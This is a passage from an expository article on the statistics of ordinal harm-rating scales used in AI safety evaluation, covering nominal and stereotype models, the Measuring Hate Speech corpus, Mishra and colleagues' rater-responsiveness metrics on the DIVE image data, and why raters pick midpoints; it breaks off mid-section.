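Darrell Bock's nominal response model (1972) doesn't assume any order among the points. It gives each answer *k* a slope aₖ and a constant bₖ, and makes the probability of that answer proportional to exp(aₖθ − bₖ). The logarithm of the odds between any two answers *k* and *m* is then

log(pₖ / pₘ) = (aₖ − aₘ)θ − (bₖ − bₘ)

As θ rises, people move towards the answer with the larger slope, so the estimated slopes put the answers in order. If the slopes are equally spaced, the model becomes a Rasch model. Renumbering the answers doesn't change the model, because its formula doesn't use their numbers.

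*Measuring religious morality using very limited poll responses* (Vista, 2018) applied the model to answers whose order is debatable. In 2012 the Pew Research Center asked 1,501 American adults whether using contraceptives, getting a divorce and having an abortion were morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. Some answered that it depended on the situation. Vista combined these answers with a question about attendance at religious services to estimate what he called religious morality.

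"Morally wrong" clearly belongs at the top of that dimension, but "not a moral issue" has no obvious place. Vista first put it just above "morally acceptable", then tried it at the bottom. The nominal model can be fitted without choosing a position for it, and gave the following slopes.

| Answer | Contraceptives | Divorce | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a moral issue | −1.285 | −1.178 | −5.328 |
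| Morally acceptable | −0.519 | −0.325 | 0.557 |
| Depends on the situation | 0.196 | 0.696 | 1.547 |
| Morally wrong | 1.608 | 0.806 | 3.224 |

The order is the same for all three questions, with "not a moral issue" at the bottom, but the spacing varies a good deal. For divorce, "depends on the situation" and "morally wrong" have almost the same slope, while for abortion "not a moral issue" is far from the other answers.

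Vista also compared the models' fit using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for a better model. Moving "not a moral issue" to the bottom of the scale lowered the ordered model's AIC from 14,527 to 14,246. The nominal model, which assumes no order, scored 14,199 under both numberings. On the BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, the ordered model with the revised numbering scored slightly lower than the nominal model (14,342 versus 14,348). Dropping the assumption of order therefore gains little once the answers are in the right order.

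The poll also shows a limit of the method. Someone who says that contraception is not a moral issue may be rejecting the question rather than taking the most permissive position on it. The nominal model still places that answer on the dimension, because the people who choose it tend to be less religious in their other answers. Similarly, raters could use 1 and 3 purely as labels for bad taste and danger to health, and the model would still rank the two points if dangerous outputs also scored worse on other questions. An evaluator can use the slopes to check whether the answers line up with a single dimension, but not whether raters had that dimension in mind.

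### Estimating the spacing

The ordered stereotype model, which John Anderson introduced in 1984, takes the order as given and estimates the spacing. Fernandez, Liu and Costilla (2019), in *A method for ordinal outcomes*, describe it for psychiatric research. The model predicts answers from known facts, such as who gave the rating and what it was about, instead of from a latent quantity. With *B* for the combined effect of those facts and *c*ₖ for a constant, the formula for a scale of *q* points is

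log(pₖ / p₁) = *c*ₖ + φₖ*B*, where 0 = φ₁ ≤ φ₂ ≤ … ≤ φ_q = 1

The φ values are the estimated positions of the scale points between 0 and 1. Fernandez and colleagues fitted the model to feedback from 70 students on a statistics course in New Zealand, treating the students and the feedback questions as known.

| Answer | Equal spacing | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 0 |
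| Disagree | 0.25 | 0.252 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0.5 | 0.748 |
| Agree | 0.75 | 0.946 |
| Strongly agree | 1 | 1 |

The step from "disagree" to "neither" covers half the scale, while the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" covers about a twentieth. This result cannot settle Jana Uher's doubts about whether "neither" belongs between "disagree" and "agree", because the model constrains "neither" to lie between them.

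Fernandez and colleagues recommend testing the order itself by comparing the stereotype model with an unordered model, which gives every answer its own set of effects. If the unordered model fits significantly better, the assumed order is doubtful. The test needs at least two predictors, because with only one, the unordered model and a stereotype model without the order constraint fit equally well.

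When two points have nearly the same φ, the predictors do not distinguish between them, and Fernandez and colleagues suggest that an analyst could merge them. In a study of 1,600 pupils in Los Angeles, they predicted an eight-level score for knowledge about tobacco and health from the anti-smoking programmes at the pupils' schools. The top four levels had φ values between 0.988 and 1, so the researchers merged them. But pupils at the eighth level presumably knew more than those at the fifth, so levels that one set of predictors does not distinguish can still differ in the quantity they are meant to record.

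### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The largest test of these ideas on harmful text comes from a project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) tried to turn people's ratings of online comments into a continuous score for hatefulness. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the public version of the resulting corpus, which has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the comments; there were 11,143 of them, all American.

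Each rater rated 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set that linked the raters to one another. Every comment went to at least four raters. Raters answered ten questions, or items, about each comment. Nine items had five options, and the tenth, which asked whether the comment contained hate speech, had the options "yes", "no" and "unclear". The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model with separate thresholds for each item.

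They found that the raters did not use all the options consistently, and they merged some of the options. In *Rating the Raters*, a study in which language models rated comments from the same corpus, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) describe a recoding that improves the calibration of the human scale. The table lists the items by their estimated difficulty in the 2020 analysis.

| Item | Difficulty, 2020 | Original options | Options kept, 2026 |
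|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −2.62 | 5 | 5 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks or defends the group | −1.10 | 5 | 4 |
| Insults | −0.94 | 5 | 4 |
| Status (inferior or superior) | −0.51 | 5 | 2 |
| Dehumanises | 0.61 | 5 | 2 |
| Humiliates | 0.63 | 5 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 3 | 2 |
| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 5 | 2 |
| Calls for genocide | 3.11 | 5 | 2 |

The 2026 recoding keeps every option for only two of the ten items and cuts five items to two options each. The 2020 analysis merged fewer options. The highest possible total for a comment's ten answers is 38 with every option intact, 32 in the 2020 analysis, and 21 under the 2026 recoding.

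Kennedy and colleagues merged options because statistics on how well each item fitted the model suggested that raters had trouble telling some of them apart. They blame subjective and ambiguous wording, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". For the genocide item, Sachdeva and Boudol give a more specific reason, that its thresholds were miscalibrated for human raters.

Rarity probably explains some of the pattern. Few comments call for genocide, so most raters would choose an option at the bottom of that item for most comments and rarely use the others. But "status" also went down to two options, although it is easier than "humiliates", which kept three.

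How raters use a scale may also depend on the question. Disrespect comes in degrees, so a rater can easily tell "disrespectful" from "strongly disrespectful". But a comment either calls for killing people or it does not, so a rater who merely "agrees" that it does may be less certain rather than reporting a milder call. Kennedy and colleagues offered graded options partly so that raters could express uncertainty. If raters used them that way, the options were ordered by confidence rather than by harm.

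Kennedy and colleagues also ran the check on average severity. In their final model, the average hate score of the comments rose with each more hateful option on every item, which supports an ordinal reading of the options that remained. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each comment's hate score already includes the answers to the item being tested, which pushes the averages in the expected direction. The researchers had also removed 31.6 per cent of the raters, some of them because their answers were much more erratic than the model predicts. Raters who used the options in no particular order would have been among the most likely to be removed.

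This selection follows from the Rasch approach, which requires the data to fit the model. It makes sense for building a dependable scale, but it is a problem for studying how people in general read scale points, because it removes some of the people whose reading is most in question.

The raters' agreement on the yes-or-no question of whether a comment was hate speech explained only 36 per cent of the variation in the hate score, so that question was a poor substitute for the full set. Some of the loss comes from using one question when the hate score draws on ten, rather than from reducing answers to yes or no.

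### Training with and without the order

Kennedy and colleagues then trained two versions of a neural network to predict the raters' answers from a comment's text, one treating the options as ordered and the other treating them as separate categories. Both versions started from RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, and learned from 28,571 comments.

In the categorical version, training rewards the network only for the probability it gives to the option the rater chose. If the rater chose "strongly disagree", a network that favours "disagree" gets the same penalty as one that favours "strongly agree", as long as both give "strongly disagree" the same probability. The ordinal version replaces a five-option item with four yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the answer is at least as high as a given option. A prediction further from the rater's choice gets more of these questions wrong,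 so it gets a larger penalty.

The researchers used the Rasch model to turn each set of predictions into a hate score for each comment, on a scale from about −8 to 5. The table compares these scores with those from the human ratings.

| Treatment of the options | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 0.858 | 1.126 | 0.841 |
| Categorical | 0.849 | 1.117 | 0.843 |

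The categorical version did very slightly better than the version that used the order on all three measures. The experiment compares two ways of training a network, and raters who saw a clear order in the options could produce the same result, so it shouldn't be read as support for Uher's view that raters see no order. With tens of thousands of examples, a network can learn from the text which options tend to go to similar comments, even if the order isn't built into its training. Building in the order should help more when examples are scarce.

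The comparison's design also makes a difference between the ordinal and categorical versions hard to detect. For items with only two options, both versions give the network the same task. Both also end in the same Rasch model, which scores the options in order, so even the categorical version relies on the order at its last step.

If anything, the near-tie counts mildly against a purely categorical reading. The ordinal version can only shift its predictions up or down the scale, so it would have predicted unordered answers poorly, yet its error was only 0.009 higher than the categorical version's. A more direct test would fit Bock's model to the original five options, unmerged and with the erratic raters included, and check whether the slopes rise along the scale.

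## Whether higher harm scores mean greater severity

The best way to check whether outputs with higher scores are more severe is to use evidence of severity that does not come from those scores. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used safe-or-unsafe verdicts from other people. The final version of the study, published in 2026 as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, is the most direct test so far of how safety raters use an ordinal scale.

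The test's reference verdicts come either from experts who apply written guidelines or from crowd raters outside the group being tested.

### Ordering and separation

Mishra and colleagues call a rater responsive to severity if the rater's scores meet two requirements. One concerns order: the higher the score, the more likely it should be that the reference labels the output unsafe. The other concerns separation: unsafe outputs should get high scores more often than safe ones do. With *S* for the score and *U* = 1 for an unsafe verdict, the requirements are

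P(*U* = 1 | *S* = *s*₁) ≥ P(*U* = 1 | *S* = *s*₂) whenever *s*₁ > *s*₂

P(*S* ≥ *s* | *U* = 1) ≥ P(*S* ≥ *s* | *U* = 0) for every *s*

Neither formula includes latent severity, but Mishra and colleagues assume that each expert says "unsafe" when severity exceeds their own threshold. They prove that if a rater's scores meet both requirements at every expert's threshold, the scores also meet both for the experts' pooled verdicts. The proof requires the scores to be independent of the thresholds, so a reference built from crowd ratings excludes the group being tested.

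Scores that meet the ordering requirement always meet the separation requirement too, but a rater can separate safe from unsafe outputs fairly well and still have two points on the scale in the wrong order.

### Monotonic precision area

To measure ordering, Mishra and colleagues start from the precision at each score, which is the share of outputs with that score that are labeled unsafe in the reference. They use only outputs with exactly that score, because including higher-scoring ones could hide a dip in precision.

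They then compare the precision at each score with the highest precision reached up to each lower score. Write Pₛ for the precision at score *s*, and Mᵢ for the highest precision at any score from 0 to *i*. The contribution of score *s* is

Y(*s*) = (Pₛ − M₀) + (Pₛ − M₁) + … + (Pₛ − Mₛ₋₁)

Monotonic precision area is the sum of these contributions divided by the largest possible sum, which is 6 on a five-point scale. A negative result counts as 0.

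Suppose 10 per cent of the outputs that a rater scored 0 are unsafe according to the reference, as are 30 per cent of those scored 1, 30 per cent of those scored 2, 60 per cent of those scored 3 and 90 per cent of those scored 4. The table shows the calculation for these figures and again with the precision at score 1 raised to 0.5.

| Score | Precision, in order | Contribution | Precision, order broken | Contribution |
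|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Sum | | 3.8 | | 3.0 |
| Sum divided by 6 | | 0.63 | | 0.50 |

In the ordered case, score 3 contributes (0.6 − 0.1) + (0.6 − 0.3) + (0.6 − 0.3) = 1.1. If the precision at score 1 rises to 0.5, outputs scored 1 are unsafe more often than outputs scored 2. Score 1 then contributes more, but the total falls because the precision at every later score has to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.3.

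### Weighted recall area

The second metric, weighted recall area, measures how well the scores separate unsafe outputs from safe ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. To calculate it, Mishra and colleagues take the share of unsafe outputs that got exactly a given score and multiply it by the share of safe outputs that got a lower one. They then add up these products across all scores.

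They combine the two metrics in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low.

### What Kendall's τ and AUROC can miss

Kendall's τ and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) are two common measures of agreement between scores and verdicts. Both count pairs of one safe and one unsafe output. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the unsafe output has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Weighted recall area is the same share with no credit for ties. Kendall's τ subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and adjusts for ties.

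A scale point that a rater seldom uses appears in few pairs, so a reversal there barely affects the pair-counting measures. This would be true of a score of 1 if the rater in the example gave it to only 10 outputs and gave each of the other scores to 100.

| Measure | In order | Order broken |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic precision area | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Weighted recall area | 0.760 | 0.755 |
| AUROC | 0.835 | 0.830 |
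| Kendall's τ | 0.543 | 0.535 |

Monotonic precision area gives every point on the scale the same weight, however rarely the rater used it, so the reversal counts in full. This equal weighting is also a weakness, because a change in just two of the 410 outputs causes the whole drop from 0.63 to 0.50. Five of the ten outputs scored 1 are now unsafe, instead of three. Mishra and colleagues report confidence intervals within ±0.01 for their real image data.

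They also simulated 30 raters scoring 1,000 items. When the raters shifted some of their scores downwards, monotonic precision area hardly changed, while weighted recall area and the standard measures fell. In another simulation, raters gave 0 to everything except the most severe items, which they gave a random score above 0. Only monotonic precision area fell sharply. The top four points had no order in this simulation, and a researcher who relied on AUROC would have missed that. The pattern held on scales of up to 25 points.

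### Good results from a rater who sees two levels

A rater whose precision jumps from 0 to 1 gets a higher monotonic precision area than one whose precision climbs steadily. Precisions of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 give the maximum of 1, while precisions of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give 0.83.

A rater could produce the second set by choosing at random between 0 and 1 for every safe output and among 2, 3 and 4 for every unsafe one. Weighted recall area would also be 1, so the rater would have perfect results on both metrics while distinguishing only two levels of harm.

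Another rater might sort the outputs just as well but use only the two ends of the scale. That rater's monotonic precision area can't exceed 0.17, because unused points add nothing to the sum. The metric therefore depends partly on response style, in this case whether a rater spreads scores over the scale.

A categorical reading can also pass this test, as it can with Bock's nominal response model. If a rater used 1, 2 and 3 only as names for bad taste, insults and danger to health, the experts would probably still call insults unsafe more often than bad taste, and danger to health unsafe more often than insults.

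### Results on AI-generated images

Mishra and colleagues applied the metrics to DIVE, the dataset of 1,000 prompt-image pairs from *Whose View of Safety?*. The 637 crowd raters in the main analysis came from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, one of three age bands and one of five ethnicities. Every pair also had verdicts from five experts. The calculation counted each expert verdict separately, so a pair that three experts judged unsafe and two judged safe was entered as three unsafe copies and two safe ones.

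Measured against the experts' verdicts, the Latinx and East-Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, although their weighted recall areas were similar to the other groups'. They could tell broadly safe images from broadly unsafe ones, but each step up in their scores corresponded less closely to the experts' verdicts. For East-Asian raters as a whole, precision did not rise consistently between scores 1 and 3.

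The results look different when divided by type of harm. The table gives the monotonic precision area for each ethnicity, again against the experts.

| Ethnicity | Sexual | Violent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South-Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East-Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Latinx raters were well below the others on sexual images, but second on violent images and close to the top on bias. If they had used the points as unordered labels or habitually kept to the ends of the scale, their results should have been poor for every type of harm, since the same people rated all three. It seems more likely that they viewed sexual images differently. Mishra and colleagues found no significant differences between men and women. The oldest raters, aged 44 and over, had the highest monotonic precision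 area of any age band on sexual images and on bias, but the lowest on violence.

Results for every ethnicity were lowest on bias, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to bias being harder to judge objectively. The arithmetic of the metric may explain part of this. If unsafe outputs in the ordered example become four times rarer at every score while the safe ones stay the same, the precisions fall to 0.03, 0.10, 0.10, 0.27 and 0.69. Monotonic precision area then drops from 0.63 to 0.50, the same drop the reversal caused. Weighted recall area and AUROC don't change, because the rater separates safe from unsafe outputs as well as before.

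Unsafe verdicts were probably rarer for bias. According to *Whose View of Safety?*, most experts and two automatic filters passed 307 of the 450 bias images, but only 87 of the 250 violent ones. The weighted recall areas were similar for the two types of harm, ranging across the ethnicities from 0.48 to 0.54 for bias and from 0.50 to 0.55 for violence. A difference in how often verdicts are unsafe affects comparisons between types of harm, but not comparisons between groups on the same images and verdicts.

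### Toxic comments and the crowd as reference

The second dataset comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), in which 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment got five ratings. Half of the comments came from the range of automatic toxicity scores where pilot raters had agreed least.

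No experts judged these comments by a set of guidelines, so the reference has to come from other crowd raters. To build it, an analyst chooses a point on the scale that divides the other raters' scores into safe and unsafe, and that choice affects how many comments count as unsafe. The reference also relies on few ratings, because each comment has at most four from outside the group under test, and fewer if several of its raters belong to that group.

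Kumar and colleagues also collected evidence relevant to a categorical reading. Raters who found a comment at least slightly toxic said what was wrong with it by choosing any number of five kinds of problem.

| Kind | Slightly toxic | Moderately toxic | Very toxic | Extremely toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 76% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Profanity | 59% | 69% | 74% | 78% |
| Identity attack | 57% | 70% | 79% | 85% |
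| Threat | 30% | 44% | 54% | 59% |
| Sexual harassment | 18% | 27% | 34% | 39% |

No kind of toxicity became rarer at any step up the scale. Profanity should have become rarer towards the top if raters had used "slightly toxic" for profanity and "extremely toxic" for threats. Part of the increase may be automatic, because only raters who saw some toxicity named a kind, and comments with higher scores had more such raters. The table still fits a scale of amount much better than a set of names for kinds of harm. Raters also agreed more about the amount than about the kind. All five raters named the same set of kinds for only 0.4 per cent of the comments that they all found toxic.

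### The reference decides who scores lowest

When the reference verdicts came from the crowd instead of the experts, the lowest-scoring groups were groups of Black raters, not Latinx or East Asian raters. The choice of reference would therefore have changed which raters a researcher identified as using the scale least well.

The agreement figures for the images show the same pattern. Black raters agreed least with raters of other ethnicities, at 0.230 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.237 to 0.252 for the other groups. Yet when raters were compared with the experts, Black raters had a slightly higher monotonic precision area on bias than any other ethnicity. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines on bias and stereotypes may have been written with the experiences of Black and Latinx people in mind. If so, how responsive a group looks can depend on whether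 the guidelines reflect its view of harm and whether most other raters share that view.

In *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of toxic posts aimed at particular communities, raters from outside the targeted community gave lower toxicity scores than members did when the posts targeted Asian people, and higher scores when the posts targeted Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women. Whether these differences count as outsiders' errors or members' errors depends on whose scores are used as the reference. With members as the reference, outsiders underrate harm in the first case and overrate it in the others.

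### Reading a low result

A low result has at least three possible causes: the rater doesn't treat the points as ordered, the rater orders outputs by a different idea of harm, or the reference is poor. The metrics cannot distinguish between them.

One DIVE image was generated from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Three of the groups, all Latinx or South-Asian men, scored it 1, and six others scored it 4. Someone who sees an offensive stereotype in the picture and someone who sees an ordinary portrait could both be consistently giving higher scores to images they find more harmful. But the groups that scored it 1 get a lower result if the experts find the image unsafe, and the six that scored it 4 get a lower result if the experts find it safe.

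The experts' verdicts are a weak reference for these images in particular. The DIVE researchers deliberately chose images on which earlier verdicts were most evenly split, and on average 4.09 of the five experts agreed. The researchers also had no information about the experts' backgrounds, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot tell whether experts and crowd differ because the experts know the policy or because the two groups have had different life experiences.

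Another problem with the group results is that they pool people who may use the scale differently. Each of the 30 groups had about 24 people, and each person rated roughly 50 of the 1,000 images, so a group's score for an image was usually one person's score. Suppose a group has two members. The lenient one gives mild images a 0 and severe ones a 1, while the strict one gives mild images a 2 and severe ones a 3. Both members score severe images higher than mild ones. But in the pooled scores, the images with a 1 are severe and the images with a 2 are mild, so the group seems to have those two scores in the wrong order.

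This is a realistic worry for DIVE, because raters of the same ethnicity agreed with one another hardly more (0.23 to 0.27) than with everyone else (0.23 to 0.25). East-Asian raters, who had some of the lowest results against the experts, also agreed least among themselves. Testing each rater separately would avoid the pooling, but each person rated only 50 images, so many would have only a handful of images at some scores.

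Differences in leniency are common. Women in DIVE tended to give higher scores than men for harm to themselves. If one woman's score and one man's score were picked at random, the woman's would be higher about 55 per cent of the time, with ties split evenly. The figure was 57 per cent for Black raters compared with White raters. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found that women gave higher average scores, both for harm to themselves and for harm to others. Among Kumar and colleagues' raters, people who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic, and people for whom religion was very important had 1.84 times the odds of those for whom it was not. These differences do not mean that the groups order comments differently.

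*DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harm to disabled people, gives an example of raters who agreed on the order of harms but not on how high to score them. Its four raters' median scores for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Category rankings are steadier than rankings of single prompts because averaging removes much of the noise, so the raters could still disagree a good deal about individual prompts.

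### How much a group label explains

No later study appears to have applied or disputed the two metrics. Several have examined the related question of how much of the difference between raters comes from the groups they belong to.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight safety datasets, including DIVE. They fitted statistical models that gave every rater and every item its own baseline. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, but these traits accounted on average for only about 5 per cent of the variation between raters. A measure of the rater's cultural region accounted for about the same. They used a linear model for graded ratings, and so treated those scales as interval.

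In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) applied a similar approach to harmful language. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and in POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, they found that no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. In POPQUORN, for instance, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. *PluriHarms* found that male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower harm scores, but its analysis did not select ethnicity as a predictor.

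These studies examine how high people score, not whether their scores follow the order of severity, so they do not directly contradict Mishra and colleagues. But they make it risky to attribute a group's low result to ethnicity. If group labels explain so little of the difference in how high raters score, a group's monotonic precision area may depend more on which two dozen people were in the group than on how people of that background read a scale. All of DIVE's raters lived in Britain or the United States, so the East Asian results in particular may not apply to people living in East Asia.

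### What to do about low-scoring raters

The early version of the study proposed using the metrics to recruit highly responsive raters and groups, and to prioritize items that such groups rated highly unsafe. The final version still presents the metrics as a guide to selecting raters, but Mishra and colleagues warn against using low results to exclude groups. Their findings support this warning, because an evaluator who dropped the lowest-scoring groups would lose Latinx and East-Asian raters with one reference and Black raters with the other.

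Instead, they recommend looking for the cause. If both metrics are low, they advise checking the scores and the reference on a small set of carefully judged items, and perhaps rewriting the instructions. If only monotonic precision area is low, the evaluator should check whether the rater never uses some points on the scale, and plot the share of unsafe verdicts at each score to find where it stops rising. If only weighted recall area is low, the evaluator can compare safe and unsafe items that got the same score to see whether they are really hard to tell apart.

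They also suggest encouraging raters to use the full scale. That advice is more doubtful, because a rater who saw only two levels of harm could follow it by choosing scores at random within each half of the scale. Monotonic precision area would go up, and the data would contain five levels even though the rater perceived only two.

Excluding groups of raters can also remove warnings that nobody else gives. *Whose View of Safety?* compared each ethnic group with all the other raters in simulated evaluations with five ratings per image. The South-Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged as unsafe between 24 and 28 bias images that the other raters would have passed. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of the items in the datasets they examined are at risk of the same mistake when raters come from too few cultures.

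## What the middle points mean and what wording can change

Middle scores on a harm scale are the hardest to interpret. Four people could each give the chatbot's diet answer a 2 on the scale from 0 to 4 for different reasons. The first thinks it would do a moderate amount of harm. The second doesn't know how dangerous laxatives are and picks the middle to be safe. The third considers the laxatives dangerous and the fasting harmless, and picks a score in between. The fourth thinks harm is the wrong question to ask about dieting advice, and picks 2 because the form has no "does not apply" box.

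Only the first rater's 2 fits an ordinal reading, because that rater uses it to mean more harm than a 1 and less than a 3. The second might have chosen a 4 after reading about laxatives for five minutes. The third has made one high judgement and one low one, and a 2 doesn't describe either of them. The fourth hasn't judged the amount of harm at all. An analyst who has only the scores can't tell these four raters apart.

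### Why survey respondents choose the middle

Survey researchers have studied this problem by asking people to explain their middle answers. *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) used face-to-face interviews with 3,113 people in Britain. Each person answered one of three five-point questions, about satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or the benefits and dangers of genetically modified food. If someone chose the middle answer, such as "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", the interviewer asked whether they had no opinion or an opinion right in the middle. Anyone who rejected both descriptions explained the choice in their own words.

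| Question | No opinion | Opinion in the middle | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Most of the middle answers therefore came from people with no opinion. When the researchers left the middle answers as they were, men and people interested in politics appeared significantly more positive about the European Commission. Neither difference was significant after the researchers removed the people with no opinion, although the smaller sample explains part of the change.

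These figures probably overstate the problem for harm ratings, because Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose issues that few people follow. Someone with no opinion can also truthfully answer "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", but not "moderately harmful".

Lindgren, Lundmark and Martinsson (2019), in *Reasons for Choosing the Midpoint in Response Scales*, asked 9,056 members of a Swedish online panel about two policy proposals, raising unemployment benefits and increasing the number of wolves. People who chose the middle answer then wrote down why. Just 35 per cent of them on benefits, and 27 per cent on wolves, gave only reasons that the researchers considered valid, which were mixed feelings and a wish to keep things as they were. On a harm scale, mixed feelings would not be a valid reason for a middle rating, because they are not the same as moderate harm.

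In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked respondents at every point on the scale to explain their choice. On the wolf question, 48 per cent of those who chose the middle mentioned a lack of knowledge, compared with at most 4 per cent at any other point. Doubt seems to be concentrated in the middle, so an analyst has more reason to trust the order of the other points.

Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, give a more favourable account of the middle answer. They tested 12 personality scales with and without it. In one experiment, 2,970 people each saw one version, and in another, 1,606 people answered some of the scales in both versions. The scales were somewhat more reliable with the middle answer, and most people seemed to use it for a middling level of the trait. A minority used it to avoid answering, especially on socially sensitive questions.

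The most likely reason for the difference is that people know more about their own character than about nanotechnology. Similarly, a harm rater knows whether an insult offends her but may not know what an overdose of a particular drug does. Middle scores are therefore more likely to mean doubt when the harm is medical or technical.

### One average, several patterns

Averaging can also produce a middle score that few raters chose. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, studied existing data in which about 25 people rated each English word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They took the 500 nouns with averages closest to 3 and sorted them into three groups by how the ratings were distributed. The table has one noun from each group.

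| Noun | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 32% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 32% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Discussion | 15% | 7% | 48% | 15% | 15% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Election | 20% | 10% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Raters split over "definition", while nearly half put "discussion" in the middle. But across the group of words like "discussion", only 32 per cent of ratings were a 3. The three groups aren't evidence that disagreement comes in three natural kinds, because the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance. With only 25 raters, the share of ratings at any one point on the scale also varies by about eight percentage points by chance.

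Knupleš and colleagues advise researchers to drop words with middling average ratings or to account for how the individual ratings differ. In a harm evaluation, dropping outputs with middling averages would be a poor choice because it would remove the contested ones.

### PluriHarms

*PluriHarms*, a set of 150 prompts that 100 people rated from 0 to 100, concentrates on contested cases. Its developers started from 5,692 existing test prompts and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (level 0) to unambiguously harmful (level 1). For a prompt about illegal gun sales, the level 0 version asks how to buy a gun legally, the level 0.5 version asks whether private sales are really untraceable, and the level 1 version asks for a guide to smuggling. The developers selected the 150 prompts from these versions, aiming for 64 per cent at levels 0.4 to 0.6.

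The raters saw an example at each end of the scale. A question about the weather in Seattle stood for 0, and a request for help with trafficking children stood for 100.

Human ratings rose with the intended level (rank correlation 0.59). This supports an ordinal reading of the average ratings, though the model's levels are only a rough guide to severity. The correlation may understate how well people order prompts on a single topic. The set includes at most two versions of any original prompt, so most comparisons are between topics, and a prompt at level 0.6 on one topic isn't necessarily worse than a prompt at level 0.5 on another.

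Ratings varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt with especially varied ratings asked which objects academic studies most often document in self-harm incidents. It is tempting to conclude that people disagree most about moderate harm, but part of the pattern follows from the limits of the scale. If ratings between 0 and 100 have an average of *m*, their standard deviation cannot exceed

√(*m*(100 − *m*))

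At an average of 50, the limit is 50. As a check, the developers also included three clearly harmful prompts, which averaged 92, and three clearly harmless ones, which averaged 6.6. At those averages, the limits are only about 27 and 25. The main set also has few prompts at the ends of the scale, because the developers aimed to have only about 1 per cent of the prompts, one or two, at each end level.

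Differences in leniency also widen the spread of ratings in the middle of the scale. Raters A and B, from the earlier threshold example, averaged 2.4 and 1.6 for an output with a severity of 1, and would average 3.9 and 3.8 for one with a severity of 5. They seem to disagree about the moderate output and agree about the severe one, although both raters see the same amount of harm in each output.

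The spread of scores alone therefore cannot show whether raters disagree about harm or use the scale differently. A better test would compare how individual raters rank the prompts, which is possible because every rater scored all 150. Two raters who give different scores but rank the prompts alike probably use the scale differently. If their rankings differ, they may disagree about harm, or one of them may be rating carelessly.

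The developers showed that some of the variation is consistent within each rater. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 a rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict that rater's scores for the other 50. The predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when the examples showed the average scores of all the raters instead. But a rater's scores would be easier to predict from earlier ones whether the rater was habitually lenient or had an unusual view of harm.

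### Reasons that did not fit the form

Raters' explanations show what else can affect a score. *Just a strange pic* analyses comments from the 637 raters of the 1,000 AI-generated images in DIVE. For each image, the raters scored both how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought other people would find it, from "not at all" to "completely". They then chose from a list of reasons covering violence, sexual content, stereotypes or hate, and other harm. The list also had one option for images that were not harmful and another for images the rater did not understand.

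Raters could add a comment and did so for about 17 per cent of the images they saw, producing 5,372 comments. The researchers read the comments in order, starting with the most-commented images, and grouped them by theme. They also counted words for common emotions.

Many of the reasons had no place on the form:

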